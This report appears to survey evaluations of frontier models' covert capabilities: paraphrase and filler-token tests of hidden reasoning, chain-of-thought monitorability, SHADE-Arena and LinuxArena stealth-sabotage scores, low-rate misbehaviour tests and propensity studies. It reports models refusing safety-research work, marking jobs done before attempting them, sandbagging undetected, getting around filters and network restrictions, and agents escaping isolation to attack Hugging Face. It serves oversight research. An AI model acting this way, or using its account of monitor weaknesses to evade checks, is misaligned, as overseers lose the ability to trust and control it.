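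We cannot tell from these studies which effect is larger, or whether people or models make better reviewers. The people read short changes in source code, while the models in BinaryAudit searched large compiled programs without the source. Braz and colleagues measured how many people found the planted flaws but did not report a false-alarm rate, so their results cannot be used in the base-rate formula. A fair comparison would give people and models the same code, with accidental flaws in some samples, disguised flaws in others and none in the rest, and would count both the flaws they missed and the clean samples they flagged.

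## Developers' and independent tests for hidden reasoning

A planted flaw that looks like an honest mistake in the code may still be obvious from the model's chain of thought if the model writes its plan there. Developers have therefore tested whether models can pursue a harmful task without leaving a readable trace. They have found little sign of hidden reasoning, but growing evidence that models can hide a plan by simpler means.

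### Omission, unwritten reasoning and hidden reasoning

A model can mislead readers of its written reasoning by leaving out something that influenced its answer, by working through steps without writing them down, or by disguising its working as text about something else. These take different abilities, so evaluators need different tests for them.

*Omission* is when something affects what a model does but the model leaves it out of its chain of thought. Models do this readily. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons, and cites studies in which models left out unflattering information. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a harmful side task, the model mentioned the task in its reasoning 26% of the time, down from 74% for Claude Opus 4.5.

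*Unwritten reasoning* is reasoning that a model does without writing down the steps, like doing a sum in one's head. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and runs its whole network once for each token. Each run is called a *forward pass*. The network has a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the results of the one before, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps. To solve a problem that takes more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it in later passes.

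A model using hidden reasoning also writes down its intermediate results, but disguises them. This would let it work through a long plan in text that a monitor can read, which it could not do by leaving things out or by reasoning without writing.

Anthropic bases part of its case for Claude Opus 4.6 on this difference. It accepts that the model can lie by omission, but argues that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning text, the model cannot be using the text to think about it step by step. The model would then have to deal with the topic inside its forward passes, where it can do far less. This argument depends on two assumptions, both of which Anthropic tested: that the text contains no disguised reasoning, and that unwritten reasoning is weak.

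### The paraphrase test

Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning appeared consistently understandable to Anthropic, in the same ordinary language as the model's answers. A well-disguised message would look like that too, so the company also ran a paraphrasing test. A paraphrase that keeps only the meaning should destroy most of any information hidden in the exact wording, so a model that relied on that information should do worse.

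The test follows a procedure from earlier work by Roger (2025) and has four steps:

1. Collect 11,000 transcripts in which a partly trained version of the model reasons its way through a mathematics problem without tools, and cut each visible answer down to the final result.
2. Make a second set in which another model, Claude Sonnet 4, has paraphrased all the reasoning.
3. Take two copies of the base model, which has not yet had its later training, and train one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases.
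4. Give both copies the problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, with 16 attempts at each problem, and compare their accuracy.

The two copies performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that whatever the paraphrase removed had not contributed meaningfully to the model's performance, so people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its reasoning on mathematics. The company had examined the same question for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a system card section headed "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking".

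Anthropic's risk report describes the test more loosely, as replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase. Training two copies is a fairer comparison than swapping the text in a finished model, because each copy had a chance to get used to its own kind of text. A finished model might do worse with the paraphrase simply because the style was unfamiliar.

The test could still have missed hidden reasoning. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. If a code let the model always solve one problem that it would otherwise never solve, the score would change by only 3.3 percentage points. The problems had also leaked. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored highly on AIME 2025 with no written reasoning, and attributes this to the leak. A copy that has memorized an answer relies less on its reasoning, so its score might not drop even if the paraphrase removed useful information.

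To limit costs, Anthropic ran the test on a version of the model from before training ended. It expects the released model to give similar results, because encoded reasoning would probably emerge gradually and most of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) was already done.

The test is also limited because nobody had asked the model to hide anything in those 11,000 transcripts. It can show that the model had not picked up a habit of disguising its working in mathematics, but an inability argument needs evidence that the model could not do so if it tried. Inferring inability from the lack of a habit is the weakest step in the argument. Anthropic expects, "without direct evidence", that the model does not generally put encoded content in its output. Partly on that basis, it considers the model unlikely to be able to work out very complex sabotage plans covertly or pass them to other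 copies.

The model's training gives some reason to expect that it does not disguise its reasoning. If a developer rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to disguise it. Anthropic tried to avoid this, but because of a technical error, the reward took the reasoning text into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. The model also learned early on from the written reasoning of previous Claude models, and some of those models' predecessors had been under pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic thinks that learning from earlier models' reasoning may help explain why Claude Opus 4.6 so often fails to mention a side task.

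### What a model can do with filler

Evaluators can measure unwritten reasoning by preventing the model from writing any reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 does somewhat better on problems if it receives *filler tokens*, such as "1 2 3" repeated, in place of its reasoning. The model runs a forward pass for every token it reads, so more filler allows more computation before it has to answer. Since the filler contains no information about the problem, the model must be doing some useful work during those passes that it doesn't write down.

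Anthropic considers the work a model can do while reading filler to be limited, because almost all of it has to be parallel. The model can look at different parts of a problem side by side, but it can't write down what it found in one pass and start the next from there. The longest chain of steps it can follow therefore still depends on its number of layers, however much filler it reads.

Anthropic used unleaked problems from Greenblatt (2026) to estimate how hard a mathematics problem Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could solve without written reasoning. Both models solved about half of the problems that take a person 2.4 minutes. When the prompt repeated the problem five times, which gives the model extra computation but no new information, the figure rose to 3.3 minutes. Both figures are far below the hours of work that the models can do when they reason in writing.

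The ability to do a few minutes' worth of mathematics without written reasoning doesn't establish whether a model can carry out sabotage that way. Anthropic expects the model to be significantly worse at sabotage when it can't write out its reasoning, as it is at most complex tasks. But it acknowledges that it has not broadly assessed which sabotage tasks a model can manage under that constraint. Deciding to leave one check out of a program, for example, might take very little reasoning.

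### What METR found missing

Claim 4 of the risk report draws on these findings to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and in carrying out complex long-term plans to do anything ambitious and harmful under the company's safeguards. In its March 2026 review, METR agreed with the claim but found a significant problem with the supporting analysis, which generally lacked direct measurements of unwritten and disguised reasoning under full elicitation. METR took full elicitation to mean either pushing the model towards these skills about as hard as training would or switching off its written reasoning.

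METR also objected to the use of mathematics. Anthropic had reasoned that disguised working should help there if it helped anywhere, because the model had a lot of training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning is among the most useful there. METR thought this unlikely, because a model has no reason to disguise how it solves an equation. It suggested looking at decisions about cheating, flattery or scheming. For example, a model that can't solve a training exercise might cheat or give up. If it considers cheating in plain words, a monitor may notice and its developers may change the training, but if its reasoning is illegible, it can cheat and get the reward without anyone intervening. Any pressure towards disguise would therefore be strongest in the areas that the paraphrase test left out.

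METR initially complained that Anthropic could have checked whether its models wrote about cheating in their reasoning when they faced impossible coding tasks. Anthropic replied privately that the models generally did, and METR dropped the point. METR also noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 often seemed to talk itself into accepting incomplete work, for instance by calling a problem "expected" or a result "directionally correct". Such reasoning is visible, but it could still mislead a monitor that takes it at face value.

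METR recommended a study that uses fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) to measure how well a model can disguise misaligned reasoning. If the model still did this poorly after such training, that would be much better evidence that it lacks the ability than Anthropic's present results are.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

OpenAI measured how much a monitor can learn from what a model writes, which the company calls *monitorability*. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

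In these tests the model performs a task and a monitor, here GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what the model did. OpenAI knows the right answer. In some tests OpenAI changes the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must tell whether the change affected the model's answer. In others the monitor must work out which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the model cheated on a coding task.

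The score is usually the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72, while a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

| What the monitor could read | Result for Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
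| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the drop in the first row occurs because Astra writes less reasoning than Sol at the same effort setting, and more often writes none or almost none, which leaves the monitor with less evidence. The gap largely closed in several tests when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, but it remained in two others. In one of those two, a set of health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared unrelated to the change.

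Wording accounts for a smaller part. On coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking a rule, Astra often described its workaround as routine code cleanup, while Sol wrote more openly that it was getting around the restriction. OpenAI calls Astra's wording more ambiguous and consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, though not necessarily deliberate.

Astra's improvement in the second row is partly real, because its final answers more often acknowledge a planted hint. But part of the improvement reflects poorer concealment. In one SHADE-Arena task, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures in a document, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them more clumsily. Both models can therefore hide information in their output to some degree when the task calls for it. Hidden reasoning is harder, because the model also has to use the disguised text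 to think.

### Control over the chain of thought

A model would need some control over how it writes its chain of thought to disguise its reasoning. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when they knew that a monitor was reading. This finding was reassuring, but the result changed with Astra.

The CoT-Control test pairs an ordinary benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words related to the problem. The model succeeds if its chain of thought follows the instruction. OpenAI reports that, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

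These figures apply only to that range of lengths. Short reasoning is easier to control than long reasoning, and Astra tends to write less, so an average over all its answers would have exaggerated the improvement. Comparing chains of similar length avoids this. The increase also appeared in all three question sets that OpenAI reported and with all eight types of instruction.

OpenAI has not established why Astra's control increased. It found that the control grew especially during reinforcement learning, unlike in previous models. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. The increase accompanied a better ability to solve problems without writing anything.

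One of OpenAI's examples looks at first like hidden reasoning. Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything except the question. It wrote a few lines about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then gave the right answer.

But a model can answer a question like this from memory, so the description of the room probably didn't help it. To demonstrate hidden reasoning, an evaluator needs a problem that the model fails when it can't write and solves when it writes about something else. OpenAI reports that Astra does not seem able to hide its reasoning on tasks that require it, and that the company has seen no evidence of steganography in the model's chain of thought. So although Astra can control the style and subject of its reasoning much better than Sol can, it apparently can't do disguised work in it.

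### Harder problems without writing

OpenAI found that Astra, with its reasoning switched off, could complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including some that require an immediate numerical answer and so leave the model nowhere to write out its working. According to OpenAI's summary, evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have increased about tenfold. A tenfold increase on the 2.4 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 would be 24 minutes, although the institute's estimate is for a different developer's model and its tasks may differ. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer users a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

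Astra's design may be part of the explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI built part of the model with *recurrent depth*, also called looped transformers. A looped network sends its intermediate results through some of the same layers again, which saves computing power and allows more steps before the model has to write anything. Looping would weaken the argument that filler can't help with long chains of steps, because that argument assumes a fixed number of layers per pass.

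Safety researchers reacted strongly. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the problem set that Anthropic used, as saying this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but, according to Gizmodo, did not deny that the company had used recurrent depth. OpenAI has said that architecture is not to blame, but that statement is about Astra's control over its chain of thought and does not directly address the growth in unwritten reasoning.

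Given the lack of hidden reasoning, OpenAI suggests that the risk of Astra evading a monitor may be largely limited to tasks it can do without a chain of thought. This is less reassuring the larger that set of tasks is, and OpenAI's own measurements show that it is growing.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model had some success. It could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without alerting monitors designed to detect this. In a simulation of OpenAI's own systems, it was substantially better than Sol at carrying out sabotage undetected by a monitor that read only the chain of thought. A sensitive monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught it nearly every time. OpenAI's production monitoring was less effective, as Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that calls in the security team.

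Monitors that read a model's actions protect better against open sabotage than monitors that read its chain of thought. Action monitors are much less useful against deliberate underperformance, because a model can take the same actions whether or not it is failing on purpose. The chain of thought was the best evidence of deliberate underperformance, but it has become less informative.

### Whether a skill that nobody has found is absent

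A model may be able to hide its reasoning even if a test finds no sign of it, because the elicitation may have been too weak. METR's criticism of the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 applies to Astra too, unless OpenAI trained a copy specifically to hide its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues proved that no finite list of tasks can expose every hidden message. Other research has shown that training can bring a language model close to the theoretical optimum for concealment, so a model that lacks the skill today might acquire it through later training.

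OpenAI has also found that Astra, when told to, can underperform on evaluations without being detected. A test for hidden reasoning is an evaluation too, so the result might have been the same if Astra had concealed the skill without being told to. Nothing in the system card suggests that this happened.

Independent experiments make the negative result more credible because they used other models and other tests. They also need to compare concealed reasoning with meaningless text of similar length. If a model does better when it writes about something unrelated than when it writes nothing, the reason may simply be the extra forward passes. *NEST* (2026), which covered 28 models, found that concealed reasoning gave no advantage over meaningless filler, although models could carry short hidden sequences. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that models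 without additional help could not get even short messages past a monitor.

This is fairly good evidence that hidden reasoning was not a practical skill for most of the models tested so far. For Astra, we have mainly OpenAI's own claim and a short description of the result. Astra is also far better than its predecessors at controlling its written reasoning and at working without any. Both abilities might contribute to hidden reasoning, so results from older models are weaker evidence about Astra.

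OpenAI notes that most of the worrying findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions in its alignment evaluations. The company says this made it confident enough to release the model. But in a later correction to the system card, OpenAI cautioned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should also consider the limits of its monitoring. The release decision therefore relies on good behaviour in tests, even though the company has become less able to check the reasoning behind that behaviour.

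*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes reading the chain of thought (CoT) as OpenAI's main bet for monitoring its models, but quotes Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". The post's author finds this combination alarming.

OpenAI largely shares the concern about the trend. If future models show similar declines, it expects soon to be significantly less confident that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It is studying whether it can reverse the increase in control, as well as methods that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. It says it will not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, and it has promised to explain its approach in the coming months.

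## Developers' tests of stealthy and rare misbehaviour

To get away with sabotage, a model has to keep its plan out of its chain of thought, complete the harmful task and avoid doing anything that looks suspicious. Anthropic uses SHADE-Arena and a newer benchmark, LinuxArena, to test these abilities together. It separately tests whether a model can misbehave at a chosen low rate.

Nearly all the published scores are Anthropic's own. VentureBeat's comparison of what three AI developers disclose listed SHADE-Arena results for only one of them, but OpenAI later used a SHADE-Arena task in its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

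### How a SHADE-Arena run is scored

A SHADE-Arena run has five steps:

1. The model receives a long ordinary job and a harmful side task, with an instruction to complete both without appearing suspicious to a monitor.
2. It works on them over many steps, using tools.
3. The evaluators check whether it completed the side task.
4. The monitor, which is another Claude model, reads the whole run, reasons about it and gives it a suspicion score.
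5. The run counts as a success if the model completed the side task and the suspicion score stayed below the threshold.

The *stealth success rate* is the share of runs that count as successes. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic averaged the rate over 24 tasks, weighting each task equally however many times the model had attempted it. The definition doesn't mention the main task, so a run could apparently count even if the model did its ordinary job badly, though in a real company bad work might itself attract attention.

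Anthropic tells the model to misbehave because a well-behaved model would otherwise score zero, however skilled it was. The instruction also lets the evaluators measure how often the monitor misses a completed side task, because they know which runs contain one. In real use, they would know only about the side tasks it caught.

The score also depends on where the evaluators set the threshold. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the monitor flagged about 2% of runs in which the model had done only its ordinary job. At that rate, if 1 in 10,000 runs in actual use contained sabotage and the monitor caught every case, about 1 alarm in 200 would be correct. A company could raise the threshold to give its reviewers fewer false alarms, but more sabotage would go unnoticed and stealth scores would rise.

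### Why scores from different system cards do not line up

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18% with monitored thinking and 16% without. Two months later, Anthropic reported a score of 0–3% for the same model, depending on how much the model reasoned. Anthropic had replaced the old monitor, Claude Sonnet 4, with one based on Claude Opus 4.6 that reasons before it gives a score. It reported no other changes since the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the better monitor probably explains most of the drop. The 18% that Anthropic used in its inability argument was therefore partly a result of a weak monitor.

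The table gives the scores when the monitor could read the model's reasoning.

| System card | Monitor | Stealth success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apparently Claude Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.6: 18% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Based on Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview: 4–5%; Opus 4.6: 0–3%; Sonnet 4.6: below 1% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Not named for this test | Opus 5: 4–5%; earlier Opus models: lower; Mythos Preview: much higher |
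| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5.1: 16–17%; Mythos Preview: about the same; other models: lower |

In its July card, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was "still well below Mythos Preview" in stealth, although Opus 5 scored 4–5% in July and Mythos Preview had also scored 4–5% in April. Anthropic did not explain why Mythos Preview scored higher in the July comparison than it had in April.

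In September, Anthropic changed the test again, upgrading the monitor to Claude Opus 4.8 and giving it the instructions the company uses to monitor its own staff's use of Claude. It also ran an automated search for the prompts that made models stealthiest, tried every prompt on every model, and reported each model's best result. Mythos Preview now scored about 16–17%, more than three times its April figure, despite the newer monitor.

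That result casts doubt on Anthropic's judgement in April that Mythos Preview was already close to the best it could do with prompting alone. Better prompts are a likely reason for the later increase, but they may not explain all of it, because the score had risen by July, before the company reported any automated search.

Comparisons within a single system card are more reliable, and they show that newer models are not always stealthier. Opus 5 was ahead of Mythos 5 on some general benchmarks, yet it scored well below the older Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in late September, matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, but we can't infer from this how stealthy it is.

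### What the monitor gains from reading the reasoning

Anthropic also runs SHADE-Arena with the model's reasoning hidden, so the monitor sees only what a user would. It treats the result as an upper bound, since its real monitors can read the reasoning. In the September card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 succeeded about 25% of the time with its reasoning hidden and 16–17% with it visible, so the monitor's access to the reasoning cut the model's successes by about a third.

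Opus 4.6 revealed much more in its reasoning, where it wrote about its plan on nearly every attempt. Anthropic found that at maximum effort the model attempted the side task in over 90% of runs, but its stealth success rate fell to zero. Mythos Preview was the first model to sometimes succeed even when it reasoned at length, because its written reasoning stayed on the main task.

Mythos 5.1 wrote very little reasoning for a monitor to read, even at maximum effort, and its success rate was virtually the same at low effort and with reasoning switched off. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra wrote similarly little reasoning. Mythos 5.1 also followed instructions about the content of its reasoning more reliably than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers the model's stealth and its control over its reasoning weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

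### LinuxArena and the difference between completing and concealing

LinuxArena more closely resembles Anthropic's own use of its models. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed it with the company EquiStamp, and Anthropic uses an adapted subset. Each test gives the model a software or system administration job on a real Linux computer and a harmful side task, such as weakening a firewall.

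Anthropic reported that in the July tests Opus 5 completed the harmful side task more often than recent Opus models did, but that the monitor, Claude Opus 4.6, caught nearly all of those attempts. Opus 5 therefore had a stealth success rate below 1%, even though it was able to do the task.

It helps to separate the two parts of the score:

stealth success rate = completion rate × share of completed side tasks that the monitor misses

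Two models could both have a stealth success rate of 1% if one completes 1% of its side tasks and the monitor misses them all, while the other completes 50% and the monitor catches 98% of those. Without a monitor, the first would still succeed 1% of the time and the second 50%. The difference matters because Anthropic's monitoring had gaps in February, notably for outside customers. Where there is no monitor, the completion rate is a better guide to the danger than the stealth success rate.

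In a similar test in April, also based on tasks from Redwood Research, Mythos Preview completed 69 of about 200 side tasks with its reasoning switched off. Anthropic took the results as evidence that the model was not much stealthier than Opus 4.6 under these conditions, but the margins of error were too wide to support a stronger conclusion.

In September, Mythos 5.1 got the highest LinuxArena scores of any Claude model released so far, about 22% with reasoning off and 13% with it on. Mythos 5, which Anthropic could test only with reasoning on, scored lower. At its stealthiest, Mythos 5.1 completed about half of the side tasks, so its 22% score means the monitor missed roughly 44% of those it completed.

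The increase from below 1% for Opus 5 to 13% for Mythos 5.1 overstates the difference between the models, because Anthropic had again searched for better prompts. These prompts markedly raised the scores of every model except Claude Sonnet 5, which stayed near zero. Of the others, Mythos 5.1 gained the most and Claude Opus 4.8 the least. Even with the best prompts, a large majority of attempts failed or alerted the monitor.

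### Choosing when to act

In these tests, developers tell the model to attempt the side task in every run. A real saboteur could wait for an easy opportunity, so the average success rate over all tasks may understate how often it would succeed when it chose to act.

In April, Anthropic tested this with the version of Mythos Preview that did best on its stealth tests, using prompts that made the model more selective about when to act. On SHADE-Arena, the model made fewer attempts, and a larger share of them went undetected. With the most cautious prompt, it acted on only one task, and the monitor consistently failed to catch it.

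On the Redwood Research tasks, the same prompts lowered the share of sabotage attempts that succeeded instead of raising it. The model again made fewer attempts, but it chose the wrong tasks. This suggests that it could not judge when it would get away with sabotage in an unfamiliar setting. But Anthropic had refined the prompts on SHADE-Arena, so prompts written for the Redwood Research tasks might have led it to choose better.

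### Failing on purpose, but rarely

Anthropic's first test of rare misbehaviour was Subversion Strategy. The company did not trust the test's result for Opus 4.6 because of poor elicitation. thezvi describes the test as checking whether a model could take one-off harmful actions at the frequency that best served its purposes. Since Anthropic had no other test, thezvi recommended assuming that future models would have this ability.

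By April, Anthropic was using the simpler test, in which a model must do something harmless, such as use a particular variable name, in 1% of its answers. The design comes from Serrano and colleagues (2026), who found that frontier models could keep to a requested low rate in some settings but did so unreliably in others.

Anthropic collected 4,000 answers in each of five settings, which makes the target about 40 actions in each. Two settings helped the model with the randomness it needed, by supplying a source of it or suggesting a procedure. The other three left the model to find a method by itself. Anthropic reported these results:

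| Model | Source of randomness supplied | Procedure suggested | Left to find a method (each of three settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2 | 18 | 0 |

If a model acted independently in 1% of its answers, the probability of seeing no such actions in 4,000 answers would be about 3 in a billion billion, so bad luck does not explain the zeros.

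All three models usually found a workable method when Anthropic supplied the randomness, but they still fell short, partly because they often reconsidered when the method's result was to act. The two Opus models sometimes returned to their original decision. Mythos Preview more often switched to another method whose result was not to act. Anthropic doesn't know why Mythos Preview did this more than the others.

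The July card for Opus 5 has no test of this kind, although Anthropic introduced its stealth tests there as a check on unwanted actions taken "rarely or stealthily". Anthropic included the test again in September and reported that Opus 5 had come closer to the 1% target than any other model in both settings with help.

Mythos 5.1 took the action less than 1% of the time with help, and never without it. When Anthropic encouraged it to think of a strategy, it tried to work out a proper procedure in about 1% of its answers, but none of these attempts led to the action.

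Anthropic points out that a tendency to act too rarely isn't reassuring in itself, because rarer acts are harder to detect. In the earlier worked example, a model had to keep its rate between a minimum and a maximum 17 times as high. If it aimed for the maximum but acted half as often as it intended, roughly as Opus 4.5 did, it would still be within the range. If it acted only a twentieth as often as it intended, like Mythos Preview in its worst setting with help, its rate would fall below the minimum.

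A rate of 1% is also far too high for a model to pass 10,000 tests unnoticed. In that example, the rate had to be below about 1 in 195,000. At that rate, a model would have a 98% chance of producing no events in 4,000 samples, so this test could not distinguish it from a model that never acts. The evaluators would need nearly 600,000 samples to expect three events.

Anthropic considers it more important whether a model would think, unprompted, of acting only rarely, and whether it could do so at all. None of the models it tested did either without a source of randomness or a suggested procedure. This is fairly good evidence about separate copies without help, but weaker evidence about a model that can use tools or find randomness in its surroundings, since the models did act when they had a source of randomness.

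### How far to trust the side-task scores

Anthropic notes that the SHADE-Arena successes in the July card were concentrated in a few tasks. The 24 tasks have equal weight, so a model that always succeeds on one and never on the others scores 4.2%. A model that succeeds 4.2% of the time on every task gets the same score but is much less dangerous, because it can't wait for a task on which it reliably succeeds. Results for each task would show which of the two Opus 5 is closer to.

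The concentration of successes in a few tasks also makes the scores less certain than the published error bars suggest, because the error bars account for chance variation between attempts but not for the choice of tasks. If 1 task in 24 is easy for a model and the rest are impossible, another random set of 24 would contain no easy tasks about 36% of the time, and the model would score zero.

Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has published a human score on its version of these tests. If skilled engineers attempted the same side tasks against the same monitor, their results would show whether 17% is poor or close to the best anyone can do. A human reviewer could also replace the monitor in these tests, since people in code-review experiments missed many planted flaws.

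Anthropic partly answered the criticism that it did not try hard enough to elicit stealth when, in September, it tried several prompts on each model and used the best one. This tends to overestimate a model's ability slightly, which is safer than underestimating it. But the search changed only the prompts, and in April Anthropic had listed the lack of fine-tuning as a reason to worry about sandbagging. The company does check samples of test transcripts for sandbagging, but in September it described such checks only for evaluations of biological and cyber skills, not for the stealth tests.

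The tests also differ from the situations Anthropic worries about, which was one reason the company gave in April for having only moderate confidence in its conclusions. Another was that its password-secrecy test puts the password in the prompt, which may make the password unrealistically hard to conceal. No model kept the password secret reliably over long conversations, but a model's own hidden goal might be easier to conceal.

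There is still no agreed score at which a developer would have to stop trusting its monitoring. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Anthropic raised its overall risk rating to low around this time because of the cybersecurity incidents, not stealth scores. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2, a later model, was still low, but described Anthropic's marginal risk assessments in general as "a function of vibes".

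A developer could set a threshold by working backwards from the harm it wants to prevent. Suppose the easiest dangerous plan requires three covert acts, and the developer wants less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three go unnoticed. If the acts are independent and the model can complete each one, the monitor must miss fewer than 10% of completed side tasks. The monitor missed about 44% of those completed by Mythos 5.1 at its stealthiest in LinuxArena. At that rate, all three acts would go unnoticed about 9% of the time.

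## What models do when nobody asks them to

Unlike the stealth tests, propensity tests don't tell the model to misbehave. Evaluators watch what it does in a staged scenario or in real work. A British study that used staged scenarios found no sabotage. But in July 2026, models broke rules without being told to during tests at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and at OpenAI hundreds of copies did so together.

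### Research assistants with an opportunity for sabotage

In the institute's April 2026 study, Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a coding assistant at an AI company, helping to change, improve or monitor the behaviour of an AI model. For example, it might have to write training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. An assistant whose goals conflicted with that aim could secretly write poor data.

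The researchers varied the purpose and method of the research, whether the assistant worked alone or with a user, and whether the model under study was the assistant itself. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the results of the assistant's actions. In most scenarios, this copy had instructions to look for situations where the assistant would sabotage the job. If the assistant refused or suspected a test, the simulating copy could rewind the conversation and try something else.

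An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and judged all of them to be false alarms, mostly cases where the assistant had given reasonable grounds for a choice that wasn't the best. They could not completely rule out sabotage, but thought it more likely that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

The early Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help. Their stated reasons included that models should be able to report wrongdoing and that an AI system should not help train itself without human approval. Refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research. Overall, it made no difference whether the assistant itself was the model to be changed. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

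An open refusal may inconvenience a safety team, but the team at least knows the work hasn't been done. A refusal is less obvious when the assistant works alone. In those runs, the two models that refused most often also frequently used the tool for reporting a finished job before they had attempted the job, so an overseer who looked only for that report would have thought the work was done.

The refusals also occurred outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format some text for the study itself because the research involved deception.

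Some models mentioned that they might be in a test. When they reasoned in writing, Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the institute could not read its reasoning. The researchers also showed the models pairs of transcripts and asked which one came from a test. With ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance, so the simulated workplace was fairly convincing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often because the stakes were so high.

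Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught, and that their scenarios would miss this. By the rule of three, even 1,000 independent runs without sabotage would not rule out a sabotage rate of up to 3 in 1,000.

### Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use

When Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 doing real work inside the company, it found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic reports that these attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, similar to the rate for Claude Mythos 5. The model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. The company found no sandbagging, malicious actions or attempts to evade oversight. These findings are consistent because a model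 can try to get around a restriction without hiding it from its overseers.

The low percentage depends on what Anthropic counted. A completion is usually one response from the model, and a long coding job can involve hundreds of them. Suppose a job takes 200 completions. If 1 completion in 10,000 contained an attempt and no job had more than one, 2% of jobs would contain an attempt. If some jobs had several attempts, the share of jobs would be lower.

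The denominator also leaves out everything Anthropic did not monitor, such as customers' use and, at least as of February 2026, some uses inside the company. The numerator includes only the attempts the monitor recognised. This matters more for evasion of oversight than for clumsy attempts to get through a network restriction, because a successful evasion is by definition one the monitor did not report.

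### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents (models that use tools to work through long tasks) on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but some escaped that isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

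Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found each other on an unsanctioned message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report says the research model was trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things.

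According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks are 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

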